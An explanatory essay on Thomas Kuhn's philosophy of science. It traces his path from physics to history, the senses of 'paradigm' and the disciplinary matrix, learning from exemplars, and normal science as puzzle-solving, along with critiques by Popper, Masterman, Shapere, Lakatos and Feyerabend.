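# Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions and the "essential tension" between tradition and innovation

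## Who Kuhn was and what he was arguing against

Thomas Samuel Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who became a historian and then a philosopher of science. He is best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), one of the most cited academic books of all time according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. In it, Kuhn argued that a mature science alternates between long periods of work based on foundations that everyone in the field accepts and rare upheavals that replace them. He called the accepted foundations a "paradigm", a word he used in more than one sense, and the upheavals "scientific revolutions". In his essay on the "essential tension", he argued that scientists themselves must commit deeply to a tradition and still be ready to break with it. Both works challenged a picture of science that scientists and laymen of his time largely took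 for granted.

### Science as accumulation

On that picture, scientists discover facts, formulate laws and devise methods, and each sound contribution joins a stockpile whose current contents fill the textbooks. Kuhn called this "development-by-accumulation". The job of the historian of science is then to establish who added each item and when, and to explain the errors and superstitions that kept the stockpile from growing faster.

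Kuhn reported that historians were finding both jobs harder the more they learned. For example, it is unclear whether Joseph Priestley discovered oxygen. He collected the gas in the 1770s, but he understood it as air that had lost its phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the day thought burning bodies gave off. The second job was hard for a different reason. Historians who closely studied Aristotle's account of motion or the chemistry of phlogiston came to think that the people who held these views had reasoned about as well as modern scientists do. They could call the old views myths, but then they would have to accept that the methods of science can produce myths. Kuhn thought historians had to call the views science instead, which means that science has contained beliefs that contradict today's. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a stockpile that only grows.

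Kuhn blamed textbooks for making science look cumulative. Scientists rewrite them after each revolution and keep from the past only what bears on present problems. Even great scientists rewrite history this way. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that gravity, acting as a constant force, makes a body fall a distance that grows with the square of the time. Galileo's theorem about falling bodies does take that form within Newton's mechanics, but Galileo rarely mentioned forces when he discussed falling bodies, and he never proposed a uniform gravitational force that makes them fall. By crediting him with the answer to a question he never asked, Newton hid the change in the question. Kuhn did not object to using such histories to train students, but he thought they were useless as evidence of how science develops.

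It is less clear that anyone had defended accumulation as a worked-out theory, and the view Kuhn argued against is to some extent a composite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there was little in the way of a considered account of scientific change before Kuhn, only a popular heroic story and some ideas about how science ought to develop, which philosophers had reached while working on other questions. Kuhn partly conceded the point in his preface, writing that his scepticism was aimed more often at a philosophical attitude than at any fully stated version of it.

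### Two philosophies of method

These philosophers mostly belonged to logical empiricism, the dominant school around 1960, which grew out of the logical positivism that Rudolf Carnap and others had developed in Vienna between the wars. They treated a theory as a body of statements, ideally axioms and definitions, and studied the logical relation between those statements and reports of observation. They left the question of how a scientist had hit on a theory (the "context of discovery") to psychology or history, and used logic to judge whether the evidence supported it (the "context of justification"). Few of them still hoped to verify a theory outright, so they asked how probable the available evidence made it. Kuhn objected that such calculations need a language of observation that is neutral between theories, and he did not believe one existed. He also rejected a view he associated with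 this school, that Newton's mechanics survives intact as a special case of Einstein's, valid at speeds far below that of light. On this view, physicists lost nothing sound when they moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's. Kuhn held that one can accept Einstein's theory only by recognising that Newton's was wrong, and he admitted that this was a minority view.

Karl Popper, the Viennese-born philosopher whose *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* appeared in English in 1959, denied that evidence could verify a theory. A false prediction shows that the theory that implies it is false, but a true prediction does not prove the theory, because other theories may imply the same prediction. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper concluded that a good scientist should propose theories that risk refutation and then try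 hard to refute them, a doctrine called falsificationism. On this view, a single anomalous result is enough to reject a theory if others can reproduce it, and revolutions are welcome because each rids science of something false.

Kuhn answered that every theory always faces some results that do not fit. If any misfit justified rejecting a theory, scientists ought to reject all their theories all the time. If only a severe misfit counts, the Popperians need a way to measure severity, and he expected them to run into the same difficulties as the philosophers who tried to calculate probabilities. This is a strong reply to the simplest form of the doctrine, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* calls naïve falsificationism. It is less effective against a Popperian who allows scientists some judgement about when a refutation has occurred.

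Despite their differences, the logical empiricists and Popper both wanted a logic of testing that would hold for any scientist at any time. Kuhn thought the historical record did not support such a logic. In the cases he knew, scientists gave up an accepted theory only when a rival was available, and competition between groups within the scientific community settled the issue.

### From physics to Aristotle

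Kuhn trained as a physicist before he turned to philosophy. He entered Harvard in 1940 and chose physics over mathematics because it offered better job prospects. After graduating in 1943 he worked on radar countermeasures, first at Harvard and then in Europe. The work bored him enough to make him doubt that he wanted a life in physics, but he went on to complete a doctorate in 1949 with a thesis on the theory of solids. He had spent some of his free time during the war reading philosophy of science, including Carnap, so he knew the views he would later attack and had once found them natural.

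His way out came through James Bryant Conant, the president of Harvard. Conant had wanted since 1936 to rebuild liberal education around the study of history (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), and after the war he started a course that taught science to non-scientists through historical cases. In 1947 he asked Kuhn to assist him. Kuhn's case was the origin of seventeenth-century mechanics, and he read Aristotle's *Physics* to find out what Galileo and Newton had started from.

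*What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?* (Wray, 2022) uses Kuhn's later accounts to reconstruct the two questions he brought to the book: how much mechanics did the Aristotelians know, and how much did they leave for the seventeenth century to discover? The answers seemed to be "very little" and "nearly everything". Much of what Aristotle had written about motion also looked plainly false, and Kuhn could not understand how such an acute observer had gone so wrong, or why people had taken him seriously for so many centuries.

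Then, on a summer day in 1947, Aristotle's text made sense to Kuhn. Its subject was change of quality in general. Aristotle treated position as a quality, so a stone's fall was a change of this kind, as was a child's growth into an adult. In Newton's physics, steady motion in a straight line is a state, and a body needs no cause to remain in it. For Aristotle, motion was always a change of state, so it was reasonable to demand a cause. Claims that are blunders in mechanics made sense as parts of a theory of change in general. Aristotle now seemed to Kuhn "a very good physicist indeed, but of a sort I'd never dreamed possible". Because the parts of this physics supported one another, Kuhn concluded that nobody could have got from Aristotle to Newton by adding facts or correcting mistakes one at a time.

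The story depends on Kuhn's memory. He did not describe the episode in either of his first two books, and the first sustained account in print dates from 1977, thirty years after the event. Some of the vivid detail, such as the four-coloured pencil in his hand, comes from a 1987 paper. But his 1962 preface already recorded his "complete surprise" that out-of-date science had undermined his assumptions, which is good evidence that he changed his mind, though not that he did so suddenly.

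In 1947 Kuhn had the idea of a scientific revolution but no account of what scientists do between revolutions. A fellowship at Harvard gave him three years, from 1948, to read history, the psychology of perception and Jean Piaget's studies of how children's concepts change. In 1951 he tried out his view of science in public lectures in Boston. Harvard refused him tenure in 1956, on the ground that his book on the Copernican revolution was too popular in approach, and he moved to the University of California at Berkeley.

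Kuhn's idea of normal science took shape at the end of the 1950s. While revising a paper on measurement in 1958, he described most scientific work as a mopping-up operation after a theoretical breakthrough. He spent the following academic year among social scientists at a research centre in California, and was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers, yet they seldom argued about such questions. He traced the difference to concrete achievements that a whole scientific community accepts as models for further work, which he came to call paradigms. George Reisch, another scholar of Kuhn's development, thinks the philosophy of the book was largely in place by 1951. Wray disagrees, and he seems to have the stronger case, because Kuhn, by his own account, was still struggling in 1958 with an essentially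 positivist idea of what a theory is, and without normal science he could not say what purpose revolutions served.

### The cycle in outline

Once he had the idea of a paradigm, Kuhn drafted the book quickly. It came out, oddly, in the *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science*, a series that the logical empiricists had founded and Carnap helped edit.

1. In the pre-paradigm stage, rival schools compete and each writer has to build the field anew from its foundations.
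2. One school produces an achievement so impressive that the field adopts it as its first paradigm.
3. In normal science, researchers extend the paradigm and solve puzzles within it, without questioning it.
4. Sooner or later they meet an anomaly, a result that violates what the paradigm led them to expect.
5. If anomalies that matter to them persist, they lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis.
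6. In a scientific revolution, the community replaces the paradigm, in whole or in part, with an incompatible one.
7. A new period of normal science begins under the new paradigm, and the cycle can start again.

One of Kuhn's examples was the study of light, in which physicists changed their questions as well as their answers each time they adopted a new theory. Until the end of the seventeenth century, some writers held that light consists of particles given off by bodies, others that it is a modification of the medium between the body and the eye, and others that something streams out of the eye. Newton's *Opticks* gave the field its first widely accepted paradigm, in which light consists of material corpuscles, so eighteenth-century physicists looked for the pressure that these corpuscles should exert on solid bodies. Early in the nineteenth century, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel laid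 the basis for a theory of light as waves, and the early wave theorists had no reason to look for this pressure. Planck, Einstein and others later replaced the wave theory with the photon, which behaves in some respects like a wave and in others like a particle.

Kuhn counted less famous episodes as revolutions too. He argued that, for the much smaller group of specialists they affected, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism were as revolutionary as Einstein's work. He also acknowledged that his scheme was rough. He called his division between the periods before and after a first paradigm "much too schematic", took his cases only from the physical sciences, and said almost nothing about technology or social and economic conditions.

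### The order of the texts

Kuhn gave "The Essential Tension: Tradition and Innovation in Scientific Research" at a University of Utah conference on identifying creative scientific talent in 1959, and the proceedings came out the same year. Three years later, in *Structure*, he cited the essay in a footnote to his remark that creative scientists must sometimes be able to live "in a world out of joint". The essay therefore cannot be a revision of the book, though readers often date it to 1977 and take it for the work of a later, more moderate Kuhn making room for tradition.

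The confusion arises because Kuhn named a 1977 collection of his papers, *The Essential Tension*, after the essay. The essay is the ninth of the book's fourteen chapters. *Kuhn and the Philosophy of Science*, a review in *The British Journal for the History of Science*, lists only the preface and two of the essays as previously unpublished.

Kuhn wrote the Utah essay before the book, so its insistence on the value of tradition was not a concession to the book's critics. The essay already uses the word "paradigm", in a discussion of how textbooks train scientists, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one of three papers in which Kuhn worked towards the idea of normal science.

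Kuhn's formal reply to his critics is the Postscript he wrote in 1969 for the second edition of *Structure*, published in 1970 with the main text almost unchanged. One critic, Margaret Masterman, had complained that he used "paradigm" in many different ways, and he tried to sort these out in the Postscript. A quotation from *Structure* may therefore come from the original text or from the Postscript seven years later, and on some points it matters which.

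He kept revising his position for the rest of his life, at Princeton from 1964 and later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Road Since Structure*, which collects later essays and a long autobiographical interview from 1995, appeared in 2000, four years after his death. He also left an unfinished book, *The Plurality of Worlds: An Evolutionary Theory of Scientific Development*, which was first published in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022). Kuhn described it as a return to the central claims of *Structure* and to the problems he had left unresolved there. Bojana Mladenović, who edited the volume, explains in her *Editor's Note* that she pieced together the main concerns of the unwritten parts from the drafted chapters and Kuhn's unpublished notes, so readers have only her abstract of those parts.

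## What a paradigm is

Before Kuhn, "paradigm" was mainly a term used in teaching grammar. *Amo, amas, amat* is a paradigm because a student who has learned it can conjugate *laudare* and many other Latin verbs in the same way. Vasso Kindi notes in the encyclopedia entry *Paradigm* that Georg Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist, had already compared exemplary scientific achievements to such grammatical examples, though Kuhn said he had not known of it. Kuhn kept the idea of a model that people follow, but he thought scientists rarely copy the model as Latin students do. He compared a scientific paradigm to a judge's decision in common law, which later judges have to apply to new and more difficult cases.

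### The 1962 usage and its critics

In *Structure*, Kuhn defined a paradigm as an achievement unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them all sorts of problems to solve.

Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity met both conditions. In the first half of the eighteenth century, some experimenters took attraction and the effects of friction as the basic electrical phenomena, others treated repulsion as equally basic, and a third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Each group had trouble explaining effects that another group took as its starting point. Several people who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, and in the 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Franklin won over the field largely by explaining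 the jar, although he never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Afterwards, electricians stopped arguing over fundamentals and turned to more narrow and exacting experiments.

Elsewhere in the book, Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean a set of beliefs, a standard, a source of tools or a way of seeing. He sometimes treats Newton's laws as a paradigm and sometimes as only part of one.

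Margaret Masterman, of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, admired the book and went through it sense by sense. Masterman (1970), in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, listed twenty-one senses (Kuhn later gave the number as twenty-two) and sorted them into three groups:

- metaphysical paradigms, such as a set of beliefs or a principle that organises perception;
- sociological paradigms, such as a recognised achievement or the habits of work that grow up around it;
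- construct paradigms, such as a textbook, an instrument or an analogy that someone can use to solve a puzzle.

Masterman's count of the senses of "paradigm" is somewhat inflated. She listed "a set of political institutions" as one of them, but Kuhn was only making a comparison when he wrote that a crisis weakens the role of paradigms much as it weakens the role of political institutions. She also granted that many of the senses were compatible. Her more serious objection was that the sociological definition is circular. If a paradigm is an achievement that scientists already recognise, she asked, how can the first people in a new science be following one?

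The American philosopher Dudley Shapere reviewed *Structure* in 1964 and found its concept of a paradigm mysterious, vague and ambiguous, as Kindi reports in *Kuhn's Paradigms*. His main worry was that Kuhn had not explained why scientists agree. If laws, methods, instruments, standards and metaphysical beliefs can all belong to a paradigm, then any scientists who agree about anything share one, and it becomes true by definition that a shared paradigm guides their research.

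### The disciplinary matrix

In the 1969 Postscript, Kuhn put most of the variety in his use of "paradigm" down to careless style, but he accepted that he had used the word in two quite different senses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share that explains why they communicate so easily and agree so often. He renamed this the "disciplinary matrix". In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one component of that matrix, the concrete solved problem that scientists use as a model. He renamed this the "exemplar".

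He also corrected a circular definition. In 1962 he had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. He now proposed to identify the community first, from the conferences its members attend, the drafts they exchange and the papers they cite, and then to ask what they have in common. He expected such groups to number about a hundred people, sometimes far fewer.

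This led Kuhn to revise the cycle. Even in the pre-paradigm stage, the members of each competing school share a disciplinary matrix, so a field matures when it acquires a particular kind of paradigm rather than its first one. This kind supplies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a clever scientist of success.

Kuhn described four of the matrix's components. The first consists of symbolic generalizations, expressions that the group uses without question and can easily put into logical or mathematical form, such as f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) or "elements combine in constant proportion by weight". They let scientists apply logic and mathematics to their puzzles. Many are partly laws and partly definitions. The Joule-Lenz law, H = RI², gave physicists new information about heat, current and resistance, which they already knew how to identify. Ohm's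 law, I = V/R, could be right only if they changed what they meant by "current" and "resistance", and Kuhn thought this was why so many of them resisted it.

The second component consists of models. Some are only aids to thought, as when physicists treat an electric circuit as if water were flowing through it. Others are beliefs about what exists, for example that heat is the kinetic energy of the particles in a body. A community can sometimes work without agreeing on its models. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all used the combining weights from John Dalton's atomic theory while they argued about whether atoms existed.

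The third component is values, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency. Scientists may share these values yet apply them differently when choosing between theories.

The fourth element is the exemplar, which Kuhn thought was philosophically the deepest sense of "paradigm". Exemplars include the problems students solve in laboratories, examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, and some of the solutions researchers later meet in journals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exemplars suggest new puzzles and ways to approach them, and give scientists a standard for judging the results.

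People who accept the same laws can still disagree if they learned from different exemplars. An investigator once asked two eminent scientists, a physicist and a chemist, whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. Both had learned quantum mechanics, but they had learned what a molecule is by solving different problems.

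### How exemplars teach

Kuhn rejected the usual assumption among philosophers that a student first learns a theory and then practises applying it. His evidence was that physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but cannot do the problems at the end of it, usually because they have trouble setting up the equations.

The formula f = ma shows why. For a body in free fall, the force is its weight, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If s is the distance it has fallen and t is the time, its acceleration is d²s/dt², so the formula becomes

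mg = m d²s/dt².

Now suppose that the body is a pendulum bob on a string of length l, at an angle θ from the vertical. Its weight still acts straight down, but the bob can move only along an arc. The part of the weight that acts along the arc is mg sin θ, and it pulls the bob back towards the middle. The acceleration along the arc is l d²θ/dt², so the formula becomes

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt².

A student needs a pair of equations to describe two weights joined by springs, and the equations for a gyroscope hardly resemble f = ma. Kuhn therefore called the formula a "law-sketch". To fill it in, the student has to decide which forces matter and in which direction to measure the motion. According to Kuhn, the student does this by seeing the new problem as like one already solved.

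In his 1974 paper *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn gave two reasons not to treat f = ma as shorthand for a long list of equations for particular problems. Scientists would still need some way to tell which equation fits which problem. They can also often agree on the right equation for a new problem when none of them has seen that equation before.

Researchers extend a science in the same way, and Kuhn's best example runs from Galileo to Daniel Bernoulli. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on a second slope of any steepness. He came to see this motion as similar to the swing of a pendulum with all its mass at a single point.

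Christiaan Huygens wanted to find the centre of oscillation of a real pendulum, such as a swinging rod, whose mass is spread out. This is the point at which all the mass could be concentrated without changing the time of the swing. He imagined the rod as a row of Galileo's point pendulums tied together, and supposed that the ties vanished in mid-swing. Each point would then rise as high as its own speed could carry it, some higher than before and some lower, but their common centre of gravity would rise exactly to the height from which it had fallen. From this he could calculate the centre of oscillation, which for a uniform rod hung by one end is two-thirds of the way down.

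Bernoulli then saw water flowing out of a hole in a tank as another pendulum of Huygens's kind. He considered how far the centre of gravity of all the water falls in an instant, and imagined that each particle then moved upwards separately, as high as its speed allowed. The centre of gravity must rise as far as it fell. Suppose the tank is wide, so that the water inside hardly moves. When a small mass m leaves through a hole at depth h, the effect is as if that mass had dropped from the surface to the hole. A particle with speed v can rise to v²/2g, so mh = mv²/2g, and the water leaves at v = √(2gh).

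All three men used the same principle, which writers of the time stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." A modern physics student knows the words and can solve all three problems by other means. But Kuhn pointed out that the sentence would have been almost useless to someone who did not know the problems, because that person could not have identified the "descent" and the "ascent" in a jet of water.

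### Why no rule replaces the examples

Kuhn came to this view after looking, as a historian, for the rules that held a research tradition together and failing to find enough shared rules to explain how smoothly the group worked. Some of the rules he formulated caused no difficulty, but there were others that some members of the group would almost certainly have rejected. Scientists could agree that Newton or Lavoisier had permanently solved a problem and disagree about what made the solution a good one.

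Kuhn drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of the word "game". Games may have no feature that they all share and nothing else has, but people use the word without difficulty because each game resembles some of the others, as members of a family do. Kuhn suggested that the problems of a research tradition are related in the same way. He also noted that scientists seldom discuss rules while their exemplars are secure, and begin to argue about them before and during revolutions.

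A philosopher could still write rules that fit all of a group's past work, but so could another philosopher with different rules. Kuhn illustrated the problem with Ohm's law in the 1974 paper. In his example, physicists have always measured voltage with one instrument and current with another. One philosopher defines resistance as voltage divided by current, and a second defines it as the reading of a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that compares an unknown resistance with known ones. Both definitions fit every past measurement. Then an experimenter applies higher voltages than anyone has used before, and the ratio of voltage to current begins to drift. Ohm's law fails at high voltage under the second definition, but under the first it cannot fail, and the experimenter has discovered that resistance changes with voltage. Researchers would proceed differently depending on which definition they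 used, and the group's past work gives no reason to attribute either one to the group.

### Ducks, geese and swans

Kuhn showed how someone could learn without rules by describing a small boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognise birds. His father points to a swan and names it. Johnny points to another bird and calls it a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. Johnny identifies the next swan correctly, but then calls a duck a goose. After a few more corrections, he can tell the three kinds apart as well as his father can, though he may be unable to define a swan.

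Kuhn pictured the birds as points in a space where similar birds lie close together. At the start of the walk, the swans, geese and ducks are mixed up. By the end, Johnny has learned to attend to features such as the length and curve of the neck, and the points form three separate clusters. He has also learned that in nature no birds fall between swans and geese.

Suppose a philosopher gives Johnny rules by drawing a boundary around each cluster. If the boundaries are tight, the next swan may fall just outside, although it is obviously a swan. If they are wide enough to fill the whole space, Johnny loses the knowledge that the gaps between clusters are empty. A boundary somewhere in between works better, but he may have to move it each time he meets another bird. Kuhn still accepted that Johnny would need a definition to divide swans from geese if he met a series of birds that bridged the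 gap between them.

Kuhn was writing a computer program to model this kind of learning. Its input was a string of digits representing what reaches the senses. The program transformed each digit by a separate function and treated the results as the coordinates of a point, so that the distance between two points measured how alike the strings were. Like Johnny, the program needed a teacher, who would specify which strings belonged together and which apart. If the strings could form clusters, the program could then find suitable functions, much as machine-learning systems now learn from labelled examples.

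The program was at an early stage and Kuhn gave no results, so it is at most an illustration of how such learning could work. He doubted that people acquire much of their knowledge with so little help from general statements. One could also object that a machine that computes distances is following rules. Kuhn accepted that there might be a complete mechanical explanation of how people see likenesses, but he denied that it would yield a list of criteria that could replace the examples.

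Kindi thinks that Kuhn drew the contrast between examples and rules too sharply. A rule does not settle how to apply it, and if people needed a second rule for that, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on. Training with examples stops this regress. By following the examples, students also come to share a sense of what is correct, which is effectively a rule. Her point seems right, and Kuhn can accept it without changing much in his account. He was arguing against the general rules of method that philosophers had laid down for scientists, and he can still say that scientists learn their craft from cases.

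### Theories, thought styles and research programmes

A paradigm in either sense differs from what philosophers of Kuhn's time called a theory, which was a body of logically linked statements. The disciplinary matrix is larger because it includes values and solved problems. An exemplar can be much smaller, and scientists can use one before they have a theory, as Huygens and Bernoulli did without Newton's laws. Masterman considered this Kuhn's most original idea. Kuhn remarked that scientists would say they share a theory or a set of theories, and he would have used "theory" for the wide sense if philosophers had not given the word a narrower meaning.

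The wide sense is closer to the "thought style" that Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, described in his 1935 book on the history of syphilis. Kuhn credited the book with anticipating many of his own ideas. Fleck argued that people who regularly exchange ideas come to share a readiness to perceive and think in certain ways. He applied this to religious groups and the fashion world as well as to scientists, and he gave solved problems no special role. Kuhn's concept is narrower, because he traced the agreement of a mature science to particular achievements. Fleck also emphasized gradual change more than Kuhn did.

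Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher in London, wanted to keep Popper's view of science as rational while accepting much of Kuhn's history. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he complained that Kuhn had turned the change between paradigms into a "mystical conversion". Lakatos instead described science in terms of research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers leave the core alone and change the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it, following a broad plan for developing the programme. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and supposed there was another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. A programme is progressive if such changes lead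 to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if its supporters only patch up failures after the event.

Unlike an exemplar, Lakatos's hard core is a set of propositions that one could write down. Lakatos also offered a standard for comparing rival programmes, and he thought that rivals usually coexist, whereas Kuhn expected a mature community to work under one paradigm at a time. Still, the research programme is close to the disciplinary matrix, and in a 1990 letter that Kindi quotes, Kuhn wrote that he had often wished he had thought of "research programme" for the more popular of his two senses of "paradigm".

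### How well Kuhn's reply works

Kuhn's reply disposes of most of the ambiguity that Masterman found. Her metaphysical paradigms become models in the disciplinary matrix, and her recognised achievements and puzzle-solving devices become exemplars. (The labels can mislead, because Kuhn called the wide sense "sociological" and Masterman used that word for a group that includes concrete achievements.)

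Kuhn did not answer her question about new sciences directly, but his account suggests an answer. The first people to imitate a solved problem need only find it useful, without knowing that it will become a paradigm. It becomes an exemplar if enough others do the same. The drawback is that nobody can be sure a recent achievement is a paradigm until a community has built on it for some time.

Shapere's objection is harder to answer. Kuhn defined the disciplinary matrix as whatever accounts for a community's agreement, and he left the list of its components open. Saying that scientists agree because they share a disciplinary matrix is therefore still close to saying that they agree because of what they have in common. Kindi defends the double use of "paradigm" by arguing that a tradition grows out of its examples, so one word can reasonably name both. That may explain how Kuhn moved from one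 sense to the other, but it does not make the wide sense more informative. Kuhn regretted the change. He wrote in 1974 that he had introduced the term because shared examples could do what he had expected shared rules to do, and had then let it cover everything a group shares. In his later work he dropped "disciplinary matrix" and made little use of "exemplar".

The claim about exemplars has more content because it could be false. If Kuhn is right, students who have memorised the laws and definitions of mechanics but worked no problems should be unable to set up the equation for a pendulum. Specialists who accept the same laws but trained on different problems should sometimes classify the same thing differently, as the physicist and the chemist did with helium.

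## Normal science and the charge that it is dogmatic

### How a field reaches its first consensus

Kuhn thought that most fields had gone a long time without shared exemplars for students to learn from. His main example was optics. Before Newton, most of the rival schools took their view of light from Epicurean, Aristotelian or Platonic philosophy. Kuhn wrote that each school emphasized the optical effects its theory explained best, and either patched the theory to cover other effects or left them for later. There were no standard methods or phenomena, so each writer chose his own observations and spent much of his book arguing with the other schools. Kuhn regarded these writers as scientists, and Newton used many of their concepts and techniques, but Kuhn called their combined work "something less than science".

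People in such a field also have trouble deciding which facts matter. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon and other enthusiastic fact-collectors compiled "histories" of heat that listed heating by mixture alongside the warmth of dung heaps. Heating by mixture later proved revealing, but the warmth of dung heaps was far too complex for any theory of the time. Collectors also left out facts that turned out to be important. Hardly any early writers on electricity mentioned that chaff flies to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off. They thought the bounce was a mechanical effect, and electricians recognised it as repulsion only later.

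The disagreement ends when one school produces a synthesis that attracts most of the next generation, as Newton did with his corpuscular theory of light. Some members of the older schools convert, and the profession ignores the rest. Researchers can then leave the foundations to textbooks and report their results in short articles for colleagues. They need not agree about everything. From 1759, electricians who accepted Franklin's theory disagreed about whether electricity was one fluid or two, but they soon decided that no experiment could settle the question, and both sides went on using the theory.

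### Three kinds of normal research

A new paradigm, in the narrow sense of a concrete achievement, solves only a few problems, and often only roughly. Normal science is the work of extending it, which Kuhn divided into three kinds.

Some scientists determine the facts that the paradigm has shown to be significant, more precisely or in more cases than before. Kuhn's example was Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century Danish astronomer. In Kuhn's view, Tycho owed his reputation to the precision, reliability and scope of his methods, not to the novelty of his findings.

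Others match facts with theory. Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, is hard to check on a freely falling body because the body moves so fast. George Atwood's machine, which he invented almost a century after Newton's *Principia*, slows the motion down. Two weights hang from the ends of a string that runs over a light pulley. If their masses are M and m, gravity pulls the system with a net force of (M − m)g, and this force has to move both masses, so the law predicts an acceleration of

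a = (M − m)g / (M + m).

With weights of 51 and 49 grams, the weights on Atwood's machine accelerate at a fiftieth of g. The heavier one sinks about ten centimetres in the first second, whereas a freely falling body drops nearly five metres. Kuhn credited the machine with the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law, and added that its measurements would have meant nothing without the *Principia*. Theorists also work on the match between theory and observation. Newton had derived Kepler's laws by ignoring the pull of the planets on one another, so he could expect only approximate agreement with observations. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their most brilliant work on improving that agreement.

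The remaining kind of research, which Kuhn considered the most important, articulates the theory by settling what the paradigm left vague or open. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb did this for electrical attraction. Earlier experimenters had measured the force with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. By Coulomb's time, electricians believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. They could safely expect a simple dependence on distance only for the force between two such particles, so Coulomb built special apparatus to measure the force between nearly pointlike charges. He found that it falls with the square of the distance, so charges twice as far apart attract each other a quarter as strongly. He had used electrical theory to design the apparatus, and his result made the theory more precise.

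### Puzzles

Coulomb's law surprised nobody, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it. Kuhn thought this was typical of normal science, in which researchers usually know roughly what result to expect and the challenge is to find a way of reaching it. He called such problems puzzles because they test skill, as crosswords and jigsaws do.

A problem can test skill only if people have good reason to think it has a solution. A jigsaw made by mixing pieces from two boxes may not have one. Kuhn denied that curing cancer and achieving a lasting peace were puzzles, because they too may have no solution, even though they are much more important than most puzzles. A puzzle also has rules. A child can make a pretty picture by scattering jigsaw pieces on a table, but solving the jigsaw requires using every piece, picture side up, and leaving no holes.

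Eighteenth-century scientists faced a puzzle of this kind when they failed for decades to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some suggested changing the inverse-square law of gravitation at short distances, but Kuhn said this would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. Scientists kept the law, and in 1750 one of them discovered how to apply it successfully.

If a whole community expects a puzzle to have a solution, a failed attempt reflects badly on the person who made it. Kuhn put this most sharply in a paper he gave at a London symposium in July 1965, published with his critics' papers and his reply in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Suppose a researcher guesses that something in the diet of his rats is making them obese. If the guess is wrong, he has to try another or give up, but his colleagues do not conclude that current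 physiology is false. In normal science, Kuhn wrote, "it is the individual scientist rather than current theory which is tested". Scientists start to blame the theory only when the failure is gross or when the best people in the field fail repeatedly.

### Astrology, astronomy and safebreaking

Kuhn suggested that puzzle-solving, more than anything else, distinguishes science from other activities, though he did not expect to find a sharp boundary. Popper's criterion was that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. One of his favourite examples of a pseudo-science was astrology. He said astrologers made their predictions too vague to refute.

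Kuhn agreed that astrology was not a science but thought Popper had given the wrong reason. Astrologers made many predictions that plainly failed, and they admitted it. Their excuses were reasonable by the standards of the time. A forecast of one person's life depended on the changing positions of all the heavenly bodies, the astronomical tables were poor, and few people knew exactly when they had been born. Doctors and weather forecasters still explain their failures in much the same way.

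According to Kuhn, astronomy differed from astrology in what its practitioners could do after a failed prediction. An astronomer could check the old observations, make new ones or adjust the theory, and each of these tasks led to further puzzles. An astrologer could not learn anything from a particular failure because there were too many possible sources of error, most of them beyond his knowledge or control. Ptolemy, Tycho and Kepler practised both, but they had research to do only in astronomy.

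Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who had argued with Kuhn about these questions when they were colleagues at Berkeley, objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that organized crime would be a science by this standard. A professional safebreaker knows the existing types of safe, adapts his tools to the one in front of him and gets the blame if he can't open it. Some criminals also innovate, as the American bank robber John Dillinger did when he rehearsed his raids in full-size models of the banks. Feyerabend's serious point was that Kuhn had described how scientists work without saying what they are trying to achieve, whereas criminals know that they want money.

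Kuhn replied that it did no harm if his description also fitted bank robbery, because he was discussing fields that aim to explain natural phenomena in detail. Such a field becomes a mature science, he said, when it meets four conditions:

- It yields concrete predictions about some range of phenomena, as Popper required.
- For some interesting part of that range, the predictions succeed consistently.
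- The methods of prediction rest on a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving them is difficult enough to demand great talent.

This answers Feyerabend but somewhat weakens Kuhn's original claim, because puzzle-solving now distinguishes science from non-science only among fields that already aim to explain nature and make testable predictions. Astrology still fails to qualify as a science, because astrologers could not say in advance which of their predictions would come true, except those about the tides and the average menstrual cycle.

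### Popper's warning

Popper, who chaired the London symposium, accepted that normal science exists and thanked Kuhn for making him see a distinction of which he had been "only dimly aware". But he thought normal science was a danger to science and even to civilization. He pitied the normal scientist as a victim of indoctrination who had learned to apply a technique without asking why it works. He was reminded of his friend Philipp Frank, who had complained around 1933 that his engineering students wanted only facts they could apply and were uneasy about any theory still in doubt.

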